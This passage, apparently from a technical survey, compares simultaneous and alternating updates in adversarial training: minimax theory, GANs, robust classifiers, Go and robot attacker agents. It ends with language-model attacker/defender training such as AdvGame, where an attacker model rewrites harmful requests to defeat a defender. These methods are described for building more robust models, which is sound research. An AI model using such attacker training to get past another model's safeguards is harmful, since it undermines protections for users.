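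Updates that never settle often follow a limit cycle, a closed loop that attracts nearby runs. In f = xy, by contrast, every starting point has its own loop. Grimmer and colleagues found that alternating updates fall into a limit cycle on a one-layer GAN on which simultaneous updates diverge. A penalty on large parameters adds curvature to a player's loss in that player's own parameters, which can shrink a cycle until it collapses into a stable point. In their two-parameter GAN, simultaneous updates with a step size of 0.2 reach this collapse at a penalty strength of about 0.27.

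For small simultaneous steps, Grimmer and colleagues' condition for a point to attract runs is roughly that each party's own curvature exceeds half the step size times the squared coupling. They assume the loss has five continuous derivatives near the point, which excludes networks with kinked activations such as ReLU. A point that fails the condition can still attract runs, because the condition requires the ordinary distance to the point to shrink continually, and a run can converge even if that distance sometimes grows.

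### Networks with a hidden convex structure

The positive results need extra structure. One useful kind is the two-sided Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition, which requires, for some μ above zero and every x and y:

```
‖grad_x f(x, y)‖²  ≥  2μ ( f(x, y) - min over x' of f(x', y) )
‖grad_y f(x, y)‖²  ≥  2μ ( max over y' of f(x, y') - f(x, y) )
```

A party's gradient can then be zero only when the party is playing a best response, so every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium. The loss doesn't have to be convex. For example, x² + 3 sin²x curves downward in places, but its slope is zero only at its minimum. The game f = xy fails the condition, because the defender has no best response unless y is 0.

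*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) builds on a theorem by Yang, Kiyavash and He about games that meet this condition. The theorem shows that Alt-GDA takes on the order of log(1/ε) rounds to reach an equilibrium to accuracy ε if the attacker's step size is 1/L and the defender's is μ²/(18L³), where L bounds how fast the gradient changes. If L/μ is 10, the attacker's step size is 1,800 times the defender's, so this theorem also relies on the attacker updating much faster than the defender.

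Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis chose alternation partly because simultaneous updates with one shared learning rate can diverge in these games. In the quadratic game with coupling 10, which meets the PŁ condition, simultaneous updates diverge at a shared step of 0.1 but converge with smaller steps. The theorem for alternation uses two very different rates, so failures at a shared rate don't show that simultaneous updates would fail with the theorem's rates.

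Neural networks can meet the PŁ condition through hidden convexity, which means that the loss is convex in a network's outputs even though it isn't convex in the weights. Let F and G be the defender's and attacker's outputs on the training data. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis consider losses of the form

I₁(F) + I₂(F, G) − I₃(G)

where I₁ and I₃ are strongly convex and I₂ is bilinear. The PŁ constant for each party is then its strong-convexity constant times σ_min², where σ_min is the smallest singular value of the matrix that describes how small weight changes alter the outputs. If σ_min is zero, there is some change in the outputs that no small weight change can produce, and training can get stuck.

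The main task of the proof is to keep σ_min away from zero for the whole run. It has three steps:

1. With random initial weights and enough hidden units, σ_min is very likely to be large at the start, and it stays large within some distance R of the starting weights.
2. While the weights stay within that distance, the PŁ condition holds, so the steps shrink geometrically and the total path has a finite length.
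3. With enough hidden units, that length is less than R, so the run never leaves the region where the argument works.

The third step requires a start already mildly close to equilibrium, as Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis acknowledge, so the result is weaker than convergence from an arbitrary start.

Its conditions are also far from those of language-model training.

| | Theorem | Language-model training |
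|---|---|---|
| Network | One hidden layer, smooth activation | Many layers with attention |
| Width | Order n³/d for n examples with d inputs each | Fixed, whatever the amount of data |
| Initial weights | Random Gaussian, on a small enough scale | Pretrained |
| Loss | Zero-sum, strongly convex own terms, bilinear coupling | Often non-zero-sum |
| Data | Fixed and varied inputs | Prompts that change as the attacker learns |
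| Gradients | Exact | Estimated from samples |

For n = 1,000 examples with d = 100 inputs each, n³/d is 10 million hidden units, before constants and logarithmic factors. Comparable results for ordinary minimisation require a width that grows only in proportion to n. The theorem also assumes that an equilibrium exists.

Zero-sum games between language models have some hidden structure of this kind. The expected score is linear in the attacker's probabilities for prompts and linear in the defender's probabilities for replies, and penalties for moving away from a reference model add curvature. But the outputs would have to include a probability for every possible text, and the PŁ constant can shrink sharply when a model becomes nearly certain of its choice. With two options, the probability p of one of them changes with the model's raw score at a rate of p(1 − p). This rate is 0.25 at p =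 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a constant that depends on its square becomes more than 600 times smaller. An attacker whose prompts grow less varied, as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' training, gets closer to this problem.

### What noisy gradients change

Most of these results assume exact gradients. If each party's gradient in the game with coupling 10 instead contains an independent random error with variance σ², a run with a constant step size hovers around the equilibrium without settling on it. With a step size of 0.0099, the mean squared distance from the equilibrium levels off at about 0.020σ² for simultaneous updates and 0.010σ² for alternating ones.

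Alternation is fast because it takes long steps, but these also make it much less accurate. At a step size of 0.17, the alternating run hovers at about 1.4σ², around 70 times the simultaneous figure. Finishing close to the equilibrium requires shorter steps, which reduce the difference between alternating and simultaneous updates.

Noise also breaks the closed loops of Alt-GDA on f = xy. With exact gradients, x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, but with noise it rises by an average of 2η²σ² every round. With η = 0.1 and σ = 1, a run that starts 1 unit from the equilibrium is typically about 14 units away after 10,000 rounds. Limit cycles survive noise better because nearby runs return to them. Grimmer and colleagues trained their one-layer GAN with batches of 1, 10 and 100 samples. At all three sizes, the alternating runs stayed near the cycle, with more scatter in the smaller batches, and the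 simultaneous runs diverged.

Noise does not reliably get a run out of a bad outcome either. Letcher reports that Hsieh and colleagues proved that noisy simultaneous, alternating and extragradient methods can all converge to spurious attractors with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Their result applies to step sizes that shrink over time.

Training with noisy gradients can still be guaranteed to converge if the game has the right structure. Fiez and Ratliff extend their local theorem about learning-rate ratios to noisy gradients. Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, prove global convergence for two parties that act repeatedly in a shared environment, where each party's objective is hidden-convex in how often it visits each state and takes each action. Alternating updates reach an approximate equilibrium in a polynomial number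 of steps and samples, even when the gradient estimates are noisy and biased. The method uses separate step sizes and a penalty that discourages one party from concentrating on a few states and actions. It also stores a separate probability for every action in every state, and for a language model, every possible text so far would count as a state.

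## Controlled experiments with generative networks

Training a small generative adversarial network (GAN) many times takes little compute, so researchers have used small GANs to compare the two update orders while keeping the generator, discriminator, data and optimiser the same.

If the results differ by more than repeated runs with the same update order do, the update order caused the difference, at least for networks of that size. The findings may not transfer to language models. A GAN's generator learns from derivatives of the discriminator's score with respect to every pixel. A language model is usually trained by reinforcement learning on the scores of sampled answers, which gives much noisier gradients. The real images in a GAN's training data also stay fixed, while a language-model defender can face an entirely new mix of requests whenever the attacker changes.

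### Runs on small images

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the speed-up they had proved for strongly curved games also appears in GANs. They trained a DCGAN, a standard convolutional design, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They also trained a deeper ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They used two optimisers, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and AMSGrad, which adapts the step size for each parameter. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they match better.

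They tuned the step size separately for each order, so neither order had to use a step size that suited the other. These step sizes worked best:

| Network and data | Optimiser | Simultaneous | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | AMSGrad | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | AMSGrad | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
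| ResNet, SVHN | SGD | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| ResNet, SVHN | AMSGrad | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

In five of the six settings, alternating updates worked best with a longer step, as the theory for strongly coupled games predicts. The evidence is fairly weak, because most of the differences are a single increment on a coarse grid and the best values sometimes changed with the random seed.

The difference in training speed is clearer. Alternating updates needed fewer iterations on both networks and with both optimisers. With SGD on the DCGAN, they also reached a better final FID. With AMSGrad the final scores were similar, but the alternating run reached its score much sooner. Zhang and colleagues show this as learning curves and give no speed-up factor. They also measure training time in iterations rather than hours, and an alternating iteration can take longer because the program has to run the fake images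 through the updated discriminator again.

On the ResNet, Zhang and colleagues also tried optimistic updates, which use the previous gradient to anticipate the next one. Optimism helped simultaneous training but made little difference to alternating training. They suggest that alternation and optimism improve GAN training in similar ways, so a run that already uses one gains little from adding the other. In quadratic games, by contrast, Lee and colleagues found that optimism also helped alternating updates.

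In 2025, Feng and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 GAN on CIFAR-10 with the Adam optimiser, in two runs that differed only in update order. Each network took one step per iteration, although the usual recipe for their loss function updates the generator only once every five steps. Alternating updates gave a better FID and smaller gradients over the run. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, alternating updates again gave smaller gradients, and also produced better-looking samples, while some of the simultaneous runs failed.

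These tests used the same learning rate for simultaneous and alternating updates, so they isolate the effect of order at that rate. The simultaneous runs might have done better at a lower rate, though. Zhang and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each order, so their runs are better evidence that alternation still helps when each order has a suitable rate.

### A GAN small enough to analyse

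Grimmer and colleagues used a much simpler, one-layer GAN. Its generator only adds a fixed shift to random noise, and each network has 3,072 parameters, one for every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image. From the same starting point and with the same step size of 0.2, simultaneous updates diverged, alternating updates cycled, and extragradient converged.

With a penalty of strength α on large parameters, simultaneous updates converged once α exceeded a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. Alternating updates also converged with α below 1. Adding a modest penalty to the loss can therefore remove the difference in outcome between the two update orders.

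However, the threshold reported for the two-parameter version of this experiment, in which the real data and the noise are both either 1 or −1, does not match the printed objective. In that objective, the discriminator's own curvature is 0.5 at the solution, the generator's is zero, and the coupling is 0.5. Simultaneous steps of 0.2 then have a spectral radius of about 0.954, so runs that start nearby should converge without any penalty. The threshold of about 0.27 that Grimmer and colleagues report instead matches the objective with its sign reversed, which would reward the discriminator for misclassifying images. The larger version uses the same objective and may have the same error. Its cycles show how the two update orders can differ in a nonlinear game, but they are weak evidence about ordinary GANs.

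### Discretisation drift

*Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the best explanation for the difference between simultaneous and alternating updates in GANs. Both follow the same smooth path in the limit of tiny steps, but with steps of finite length they drift away from it in different ways.

Rosca and colleagues calculate the drift by finding a slightly altered game whose smooth path stays close to the actual steps. For a zero-sum game with equal step sizes, the altered losses are:

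```
Simultaneous:
    x minimises    f + (η/4)|grad_x f|² - (η/4)|grad_y f|²
    y minimises   -f - (η/4)|grad_x f|² + (η/4)|grad_y f|²

Alternating, x first:
    x minimises    f + (η/4)|grad_x f|² - (η/4)|grad_y f|²
    y minimises   -f + (η/4)|grad_x f|² + (η/4)|grad_y f|²
```

Here x is the discriminator and y the generator. Each loss has a self term, which favours parameters where the party's own gradient is small, and an interaction term, which involves the opponent's gradient. With simultaneous updates, both interaction terms have a minus sign, which pushes each party to make the other's gradient larger. With alternating updates, the sign flips for the party that moves second.

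The flip comes from the timing of the updates. On the smooth path, each party would respond to the other's position throughout the round, which averages out to its position at the midpoint. In a simultaneous step, both respond to a position half a step behind that midpoint. In an alternating step, the first party still does, but the second responds to a position half a step ahead of it.

For f = xy, the simultaneous interaction terms push both x and y outward, which produces the spiral. Alternation reverses the push on y, so the two pushes cancel over a full loop. The altered losses match the discrete steps up to an error of order η³ per step, so they are reliable only when steps are small.

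If the step sizes differ, the coefficient of |grad_x f|² in the generator's alternating loss becomes (2η_x − η_y)/4, which is positive only if the discriminator's step size is more than half the generator's. Alternation therefore reverses the harmful push only at those learning-rate ratios. Splitting one network's step into several smaller ones shrinks its self term but leaves the interaction terms unchanged.

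Momentum also changes the interaction term. In Feng and colleagues' version of the calculation, the push on the second party is proportional to 1 + β for simultaneous updates and 3β − 1 for alternating ones, where β is the momentum coefficient. Alternation reverses the push only when β is below 1/3. It reduces the push by two thirds at β = 0.5, but by only about a tenth at β = 0.9. The benefit of alternation may therefore depend on the momentum coefficient.

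### Removing the drift

Rosca and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10 with GANs that had millions of parameters per network. They used the original zero-sum loss and plain SGD, without momentum, so that the optimiser would not hide the drift. They tried four learning rates for each network and five random seeds, and plotted the best tenth of the runs. They scored the images with the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier assigns each image to a class with high confidence and the images cover many classes.

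Simultaneous updates did substantially worse than alternating ones. Rosca and colleagues also trained with a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the gradients several times per step and stays much closer to the smooth path. With equal learning rates, this method did better than simultaneous updates, so finite steps, and not only the game itself, contributed to the poor performance of simultaneous updates.

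They also varied the ratio of the discriminator's learning rate to the generator's from 0.1 to 5. Alternating updates worked best at ratios above 0.5, where the formula predicts that the second party's interaction term becomes helpful. Simultaneous updates gained no advantage at those ratios.

The most direct test added penalties to the two losses that exactly cancelled the interaction terms:

```
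Discriminator's loss:   add (η_x/4)|grad_y f|²
Generator's loss:       add (η_y/4)|grad_x f|²
```

With these penalties, simultaneous SGD improved greatly, matching the Runge-Kutta results. It also reached the same peak score as Adam, though it needed more iterations and varied more between seeds. This is stronger evidence than comparing the two update orders alone, because the penalties remove the proposed cause while leaving the order unchanged. The improvement is in the best results across the whole range of learning rates, so the penalties may not help at a particular rate.

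With alternating updates, cancelling both interaction terms sometimes made training worse. This fits the theory, because the generator's term is the helpful one at many learning-rate ratios. Cancelling only the discriminator's term made the results less sensitive to the training settings.

The advantage of alternation nearly disappeared when Rosca and colleagues switched to the non-saturating loss, the non-zero-sum version that Inkawhich's tutorial uses. But the switch to a non-zero-sum game can't be the only reason. Alternation still helped Zhang and colleagues' ResNet, which used a hinge loss. That game isn't zero-sum either, because the discriminator gains nothing more once its scores pass a margin, while the generator's loss has no such limit. Rosca and colleagues recommend checking the effect separately for each game.

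Alternating updates can do harm when the two parties cooperate. Rosca and colleagues split an ordinary MNIST classifier into two halves that minimised the same loss. Their formula predicts that alternating updates push the second half towards parameters where the first half's gradient is larger. In the experiment, alternating updates did lead to larger gradients and less stable training than simultaneous updates.

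### The case for simultaneous training

Faster convergence on the training data doesn't guarantee better performance on new data. FID and the Inception Score don't show whether a generator generalises, because one that copied its training images could score well on both. In *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) directly measure the generalisation gap, which is the worst-case loss on the whole population minus the worst-case loss on the training examples.

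The paper compares simultaneous gradient steps with GDmax, in which the opponent finds its full best response before every step of the learner. Despite its title, it doesn't compare simultaneous updates with one-step alternation. The learner is the defender in adversarial training and the generator in the paper's GAN experiments.

Farnia and Ozdaglar base their argument on stability, which is how much the trained model changes when one training example is replaced. If a single replacement barely changes the model's loss on any example, the model can't depend much on the particular examples it trained on. They therefore bound how far apart two runs can drift when their datasets differ in one example. A best-responding opponent can magnify a small difference between the two learners by up to the condition number κ, and the learners then react to that larger difference. An opponent that takes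 one modest gradient step magnifies the initial difference less.

For n training examples and T steps, the bounds on the generalisation gap grow as follows, leaving out constant factors:

```
Simultaneous:    T^(q/(q+1)) / n    with q = (r + 1)cℓ
Best response:   T^(q/(q+1)) / n    with q = (κ/2 + 1)cℓ
```

Here ℓ limits how fast the gradient changes, the learner's step size at time t is c/t, and the opponent's is r² times as large. The simultaneous bound grows more slowly if r is below κ/2. With κ = 10, equal step sizes and cℓ = 1, the simultaneous bound grows as T^(2/3) and the other as T^(6/7). These growth terms differ by a factor of about nine after 100,000 steps.

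The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth, has bounded gradients, and is strongly concave in the opponent's parameters, which isn't true of neural networks in general. Without strong concavity, Farnia and Ozdaglar still give a bound for simultaneous steps but not for best responses. These bounds are upper limits on the gap, so a smaller bound for one method doesn't prove that its actual gap is smaller.

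Lei, Yang and colleagues (2021) raise a more serious objection in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems*. They point out that the stability argument supports only a weaker guarantee than the one Farnia and Ozdaglar state. This weaker guarantee covers opponents chosen without reference to the particular model that training produced. It does not cover an attacker who studies the finished defender for weaknesses, which is usually the attacker that matters. Lei and colleagues prove a bound on the stronger, worst-case measure for alternating updates, under a PŁ condition and strong concavity in the opponent, so good generalisation guarantees are not unique to simultaneous training.

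Farnia and Ozdaglar trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. One version took one discriminator step per generator step and the other took 100, and each run lasted 100,000 iterations. With one discriminator step, the estimated loss was similar on training and test images, but with 100, a considerable gap between the two losses appeared after about 30,000 iterations and grew until about 60,000.

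This is good evidence that a heavily trained opponent can overfit, but it has little bearing on update order, because one-step alternation would have given the discriminator no extra training. The discriminator in the second version took 100 times as many steps at five times the learning rate, so it had far more opportunity to memorise the training images.

The instability that keeps simultaneous updates from converging can also make a model perform worse on new data. Farnia and Ozdaglar trained on 1,000 random vectors in a bilinear game, where simultaneous steps spiral outward. The generalisation gap grew exponentially for the first 15,000 iterations, until the parameters reached their set limits, and then oscillated with an amplitude of about 6.2. With the proximal point method, which makes each step depend on the parameters it leads to, the gap stayed below 0.5 for all 20,000 iterations.

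## Training in rounds: robust image classifiers and game-playing agents

The standard way to train a robust image classifier is an uneven form of block alternation. For each batch of images, the attacker takes several steps while the classifier's weights stay fixed, and then the classifier takes one step on the altered images. "Free" adversarial training uses less computation by updating the alterations and the weights at the same time. Below, x is the classifier's weights, y is the alterations to the current batch, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

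```
Standard, for each batch:
    y = a random allowed alteration
    K times: y = clip(y + s sign(grad_y f(x, y)))    # x frozen
    x = x - η grad_x f(x, y)

Free, for each batch, repeat m times:
    a = grad_x f(x, y)
    b = grad_y f(x, y)             # from the same backward pass
    x = x - η a
    y = clip(y + ε sign(b))        # y carries over to the next batch
```

Mądry and colleagues used 7 attack steps per batch on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. Their CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labeled 87.3 percent of unaltered test images and 45.8 percent of those altered by a 20-step attack. Their MNIST classifier correctly labeled 98.8 percent of unaltered images and 89.3 percent under 100-step attacks from 20 starting points. In both runs, the loss on altered training images fell steadily, without the endless loop seen in f = xy.

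### An attacker without memory

One likely reason is that the attacker keeps nothing from one batch to the next. In f = xy, if the attacker restarts from y = 0 every round and takes 10 steps of 0.1, it reaches y = x. A defender step of 0.1 then shrinks x by 10 percent, so x converges to the solution. If the attacker instead continues from its previous y, as an attacker model with its own weights does, x and y circle the solution forever with the same step sizes.

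Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*. If the attacker always runs the same smooth search from scratch, the defender only has to minimise one function, f(x, A(x)), where x is the defender's weights and A(x) is the attack the search returns. Gradient descent on that function makes nearly steady progress and can't fall into a limit cycle. However, the gradient must include a term for how the attack changes as the weights change, and standard adversarial training leaves that term out. Mądry and colleagues' search also fails the smoothness condition, because it uses only the sign of each gradient.

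The guarantee avoids the hardness results for minimax problems because it is weaker, covering only the attacks that the search finds. If the attacker in f = xy restarts from 0.5 instead of 0, the same steps bring x to −0.5, which is not the solution.

Mądry and colleagues justify their weight updates with Danskin's theorem. It implies that, for a smooth enough loss, the gradient at the worst attack gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The researchers acknowledge that their networks aren't smooth and that their search only approximates the worst attack. According to the 2024 paper *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, a later correction showed that a step in this direction can raise the worst-case loss.

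When several attacks are equally strong, responding to only one can make the defender more vulnerable to another. In Jin and colleagues' game, attacks at π and −π are equally strong when the defender is at x = 0. If the defender responds to the attack at π by moving to x = −0.1, the loss from that attack falls from 1 to about 0.94, but the loss from the other rises to about 1.06. One remedy is to compute several attacks and combine their gradients into an update direction that lowers the largest loss.

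### Both steps from one gradient

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training against a 7-step attacker takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the free method, which removes nearly all of this extra computation. One backward pass gives the gradients for both the weights and the images, so the updates are simultaneous, even though the code changes the weights first. The program replays each batch m times to give the attacker several steps, and divides the number of passes through the dataset by m to compensate.

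| Data | Training method | Unaltered images | Under attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| CIFAR-10 | Free, 8 replays | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |
| CIFAR-100 | Free, 8 replays | 62.1% | 25.9% | 780 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard, 7 steps | 59.9% | 22.8% | 5,157 |
| ImageNet | Free, 4 replays | 60.2% | 31.8% | 3,016 |
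| ImageNet | Standard, 2 steps | 64.1% | 36.3% | 10,435 |

The test attacks used 20 steps on the two CIFAR sets and 100 on ImageNet. Free training matched or slightly beat the standard method on CIFAR in about a seventh of the time. On ImageNet, it was 4.5 points less robust than the standard method, which took about three and a half times as long.

Simultaneous updates can therefore train a robust classifier, but we can't tell from this comparison whether they are better or worse than alternating ones, because the two methods also differ in the attacker's step size, its memory and the number of times each batch repeats. A clean test would change the free method only by recomputing the attacker's gradient after the weight step, which would roughly double the computation.

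Later work found limits to the speed and stability of free training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) notes that it still took over 10 hours on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training can take minutes. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reused gradients in a similar way while training on a mix of clean and altered images, and found that doing so naively made training unstable. The paper suggests that the cause was batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using averages, because the program used one set of averages to create the attacks and another to train on them. If so, the instability came from a mismatch between two versions of the network rather than from the update order. Free training is still used, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), and as a baseline in *SORA* (2026).

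Strict alternation can also fail when the attacker takes only one step. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the classifier learns to resist one-step attacks but loses its resistance to longer ones. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against fresh one-step attacks. Its accuracy under a 10-step attack fell from 42.6 percent at its best checkpoint to 1.5 percent by the end of training.

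### Why a linear classifier keeps flipping

Standard adversarial training updates the classifier once per attack. Balcan and colleagues study what happens when the classifier instead trains until it reaches its best response to each attack. Their classifier adds up weighted features of an input and predicts a label of +1 or −1 from the sign of the total. A feature's average is μ for inputs labelled +1 and −μ for inputs labelled −1, and the attacker can shift every feature by up to ε. A feature is robust if |μ| is larger than ε. Otherwise, the attacker can move its average to zero or past it.

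In their synthetic experiment, the weak features have μ = 0.01 and the attacker has ε = 0.02. For inputs labelled +1, the rounds go like this:

1. The average is 0.01, so the classifier gives the feature a positive weight.
2. The attacker lowers the feature by 0.02, which makes the average −0.01.
3. The classifier retrains on the altered data and makes the weight negative.
4. The attacker now raises the original feature by 0.02, which makes the average 0.03.
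5. The classifier retrains and makes the weight positive, and the attacker returns to step 2.

Balcan and colleagues prove that a nonzero weight on a weak feature never keeps its sign in the next round. The weight could still settle at zero, so they also prove that the classifier keeps relying on weak features. For this second result, they assume a strong enough penalty on large weights and data with one robust but unreliable feature and many weak ones that together predict the label well.

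At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts each weak feature by only 0.01, which makes its average zero. The feature then carries no useful signal, so the classifier gives it zero weight, and the attacker gains nothing from a different shift. Every equilibrium has this same classifier. But if the weight is even slightly above or below zero, the attacker's best response is the full shift of 0.02, so best-response play overshoots the equilibrium.

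The convergence condition for quadratic games, b² < ac, cannot hold here because the attacker's loss has no curvature of its own. Switching from alternating to simultaneous updates wouldn't help either, because simultaneous best responses are equivalent to two separate alternating runs, and the weights would keep flipping in each.

The synthetic data had 2,000 weak features and one robust feature that matched the label 70 percent of the time. Alternating training produced a classifier that labelled every unaltered input correctly but was not robust on any of them. Balcan and colleagues compared alternating training with a method that puts the formula for the worst attack directly into the loss and minimises the result. The classifier trained this way scored 70 percent on both measures, as expected if it relied only on the robust feature.

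They then trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with five gradient steps per round. After 10 rounds, robust accuracy was about 20 percent with alternation and 80 percent with the formula. With only one gradient step per round, the two methods did about equally well. The alternating method's robust accuracy was about 10 points lower with two steps per round than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three.

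The one-step result, which Balcan and colleagues call surprising, follows from the fact that both methods have the same gradient just after the attacker has moved. They differ only once the weights have changed and the attack is out of date. The flipping is therefore a danger of long defender blocks, and the theorem doesn't imply that standard training, with its single weight step per attack, will fail in the same way.

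### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

Robey and colleagues object to the zero-sum game itself. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. Lowering this loss is a sound goal for the defender because it limits the number of errors. But an attacker can raise the loss without causing any errors.

Suppose an attacker can choose between two attacks on a classifier with 10 classes. Under the first, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 11 percent, one wrong class 9 percent and the other eight 10 percent each. Under the second, it gives the correct class 49 percent and a wrong class 51 percent. The loss is about 2.2 under the first attack and about 0.7 under the second, so an attacker maximizing the loss chooses the first, even though only the second makes the classifier wrong.

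Their attacker instead maximises the margin, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. It runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, so the two no longer share a loss.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 10-step attackers. The table gives accuracy under a 10-step attack and under a stronger one called APGD.

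| Training attacker | 10-step attack, best checkpoint | 10-step attack, last checkpoint | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 46.7% | 39.9% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| Margin | 45.7% | 45.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |

The margin attacker hardly changes the best checkpoint, but it prevents most of the later decline, known as robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues conclude that the wrong attacker objective causes this decline. The result supports their conclusion, though it comes from one dataset and one network design, and the margin attacker also runs nine searches while the other attacker runs one.

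The new objective wouldn't stop the flipping in Balcan and colleagues' game. With only two classes, cross-entropy rises whenever the margin does, so both objectives lead to the same attack. For their linear classifier, that attack still shifts every feature with a nonzero weight by the full amount.

### Rounds between simulated robots

With game-playing agents, the attacker again has a memory, and training usually runs in long blocks. In YouShallNotPass, a simulated humanoid runner tries to cross a line behind a blocker. A runner and a blocker first trained together until they were about evenly matched. A new blocker, trained from scratch against the frozen runner, then learned to win without touching it, by adopting poses that disrupted the runner's behavior.

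After training against the new blocker, the runner learned to beat that blocker but began losing to the original one. Training against both blockers restored the runner's performance until another new blocker beat it, but that blocker lost to the original runner. In a game of this kind, cycling means that a player gets better against its latest opponent but worse against an older one.

Later experiments varied the opponents and made the training blocks progressively longer. With one runner and one blocker, the advantage kept swinging between them. When the runner faced the frozen original blocker in half its games, the rewards settled after some early swings. Against five trainable blockers and the original, the runner generally lost. Block length was not clearly related to robustness.

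Matches between the saved agents also produced loops, in which A beats B, B beats C, and so on back to A. These loops were weak, with the narrowest win rate in one only about 54 percent, so they are less convincing evidence of cycling than the runner's failure against its old opponent.

### Nine rounds of Go

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. The experiment started with KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and an attacker that beat it in 97 percent of games. In each of nine rounds, the defender trained first, playing 18 percent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new defender, which was kept frozen.

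KataGo looks ahead before each move, and "visits" measure how much it searches. The attacker began each round against a defender with little search and faced one with more search after winning most of its games, usually 75 percent. The highest level of search it reached is therefore a rough measure of its progress. Compute is given in days on one graphics processor.

| Round | Defender's cost | Attacker's cost | Highest level reached (visits) |
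|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The ninth attacker, which trained for longer than most, beat the final defender in 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. It also beat every earlier defender, including those from rounds 5, 6 and 8. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that the attackers in those rounds had got stuck, not that the defenders were unusually strong. Because a weak attacker can make training look as if it has converged, an engineer who stopped after round 8 might have concluded that the defender was nearly secure.

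Two more attackers, trained only against the final defender and with less than a tenth of its training compute, won 81 and 91 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 and 5 percent at 4,096 visits. So the nine rounds made some attacks harder to find. They also seem to have weakened the defender in ordinary play, since the original KataGo won 66 percent of games against it.

KataGo's developer was running a looser form of the same process, adding positions based on known attacks to the program's regular training. Researchers then trained new attackers against successive versions of KataGo.

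| KataGo version | New attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | 97% |
| May 2023 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 75% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rise after 2023 doesn't mean the defence got worse. Each fix worked against the attacks it targeted. The attacker that won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version won only 3 percent against the May 2024 version.

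Tseng and colleagues played every attacker from the nine rounds against every defender. With at least 16 visits, defenders typically beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, whereas cycling would have made late defenders start losing to early attackers again. But the defender's training data still included games from every previous round, which makes the process closer to fictitious play than to a best response to the latest opponent. The retained games may have prevented cycling, as the original blocker seems to have done in YouShallNotPass.

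None of these agent experiments included a simultaneous run, so they can't separate the effect of update order from the effects of block length, retained data and attacker strength. In Go, the attackers used 18 times as much compute as the defenders, so on equal hardware, training both at once would have shortened the nine rounds by only about 5 percent. Each attacker would also have had to train against a defender one round older.

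## Training runs with language-model attackers and defenders

Researchers have trained language-model attackers and defenders against each other using either simultaneous or alternating updates. Both approaches have produced defenders that resist far more attacks than the models they started from. The systems also differ in their models, rewards and learning methods, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of update order.

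Most of these training runs use one of two learning methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes two texts and a judge's choice between them, and makes the chosen text more likely relative to the rejected one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several attempts at the same task and makes the above-average ones more likely.

### AdvGame: one batch for both models

In the main AdvGame experiment, the attacker and defender both start from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model acts as judge. Each round begins with a batch of 32 requests, some harmful and some harmless. For each request:

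1. The attacker writes two new versions.
2. The judge rejects any version that has lost the original intent.
3. The defender writes two answers to each remaining version.
4. The judge picks the better answer in each pair.
5. The judge compares the two versions by looking at their better answers, and picks the more successful attack.
6. Both models train on the judge's choices.

Step 5 gives the attacker a preview of the defender's next update. The defender is about to learn to prefer the better answers, so an attack that works against those answers is more likely to work after the update. The two models still update simultaneously, but the attacker gets part of the benefit of moving second. Paulus and colleagues found that removing this preview made the final defender slightly worse.

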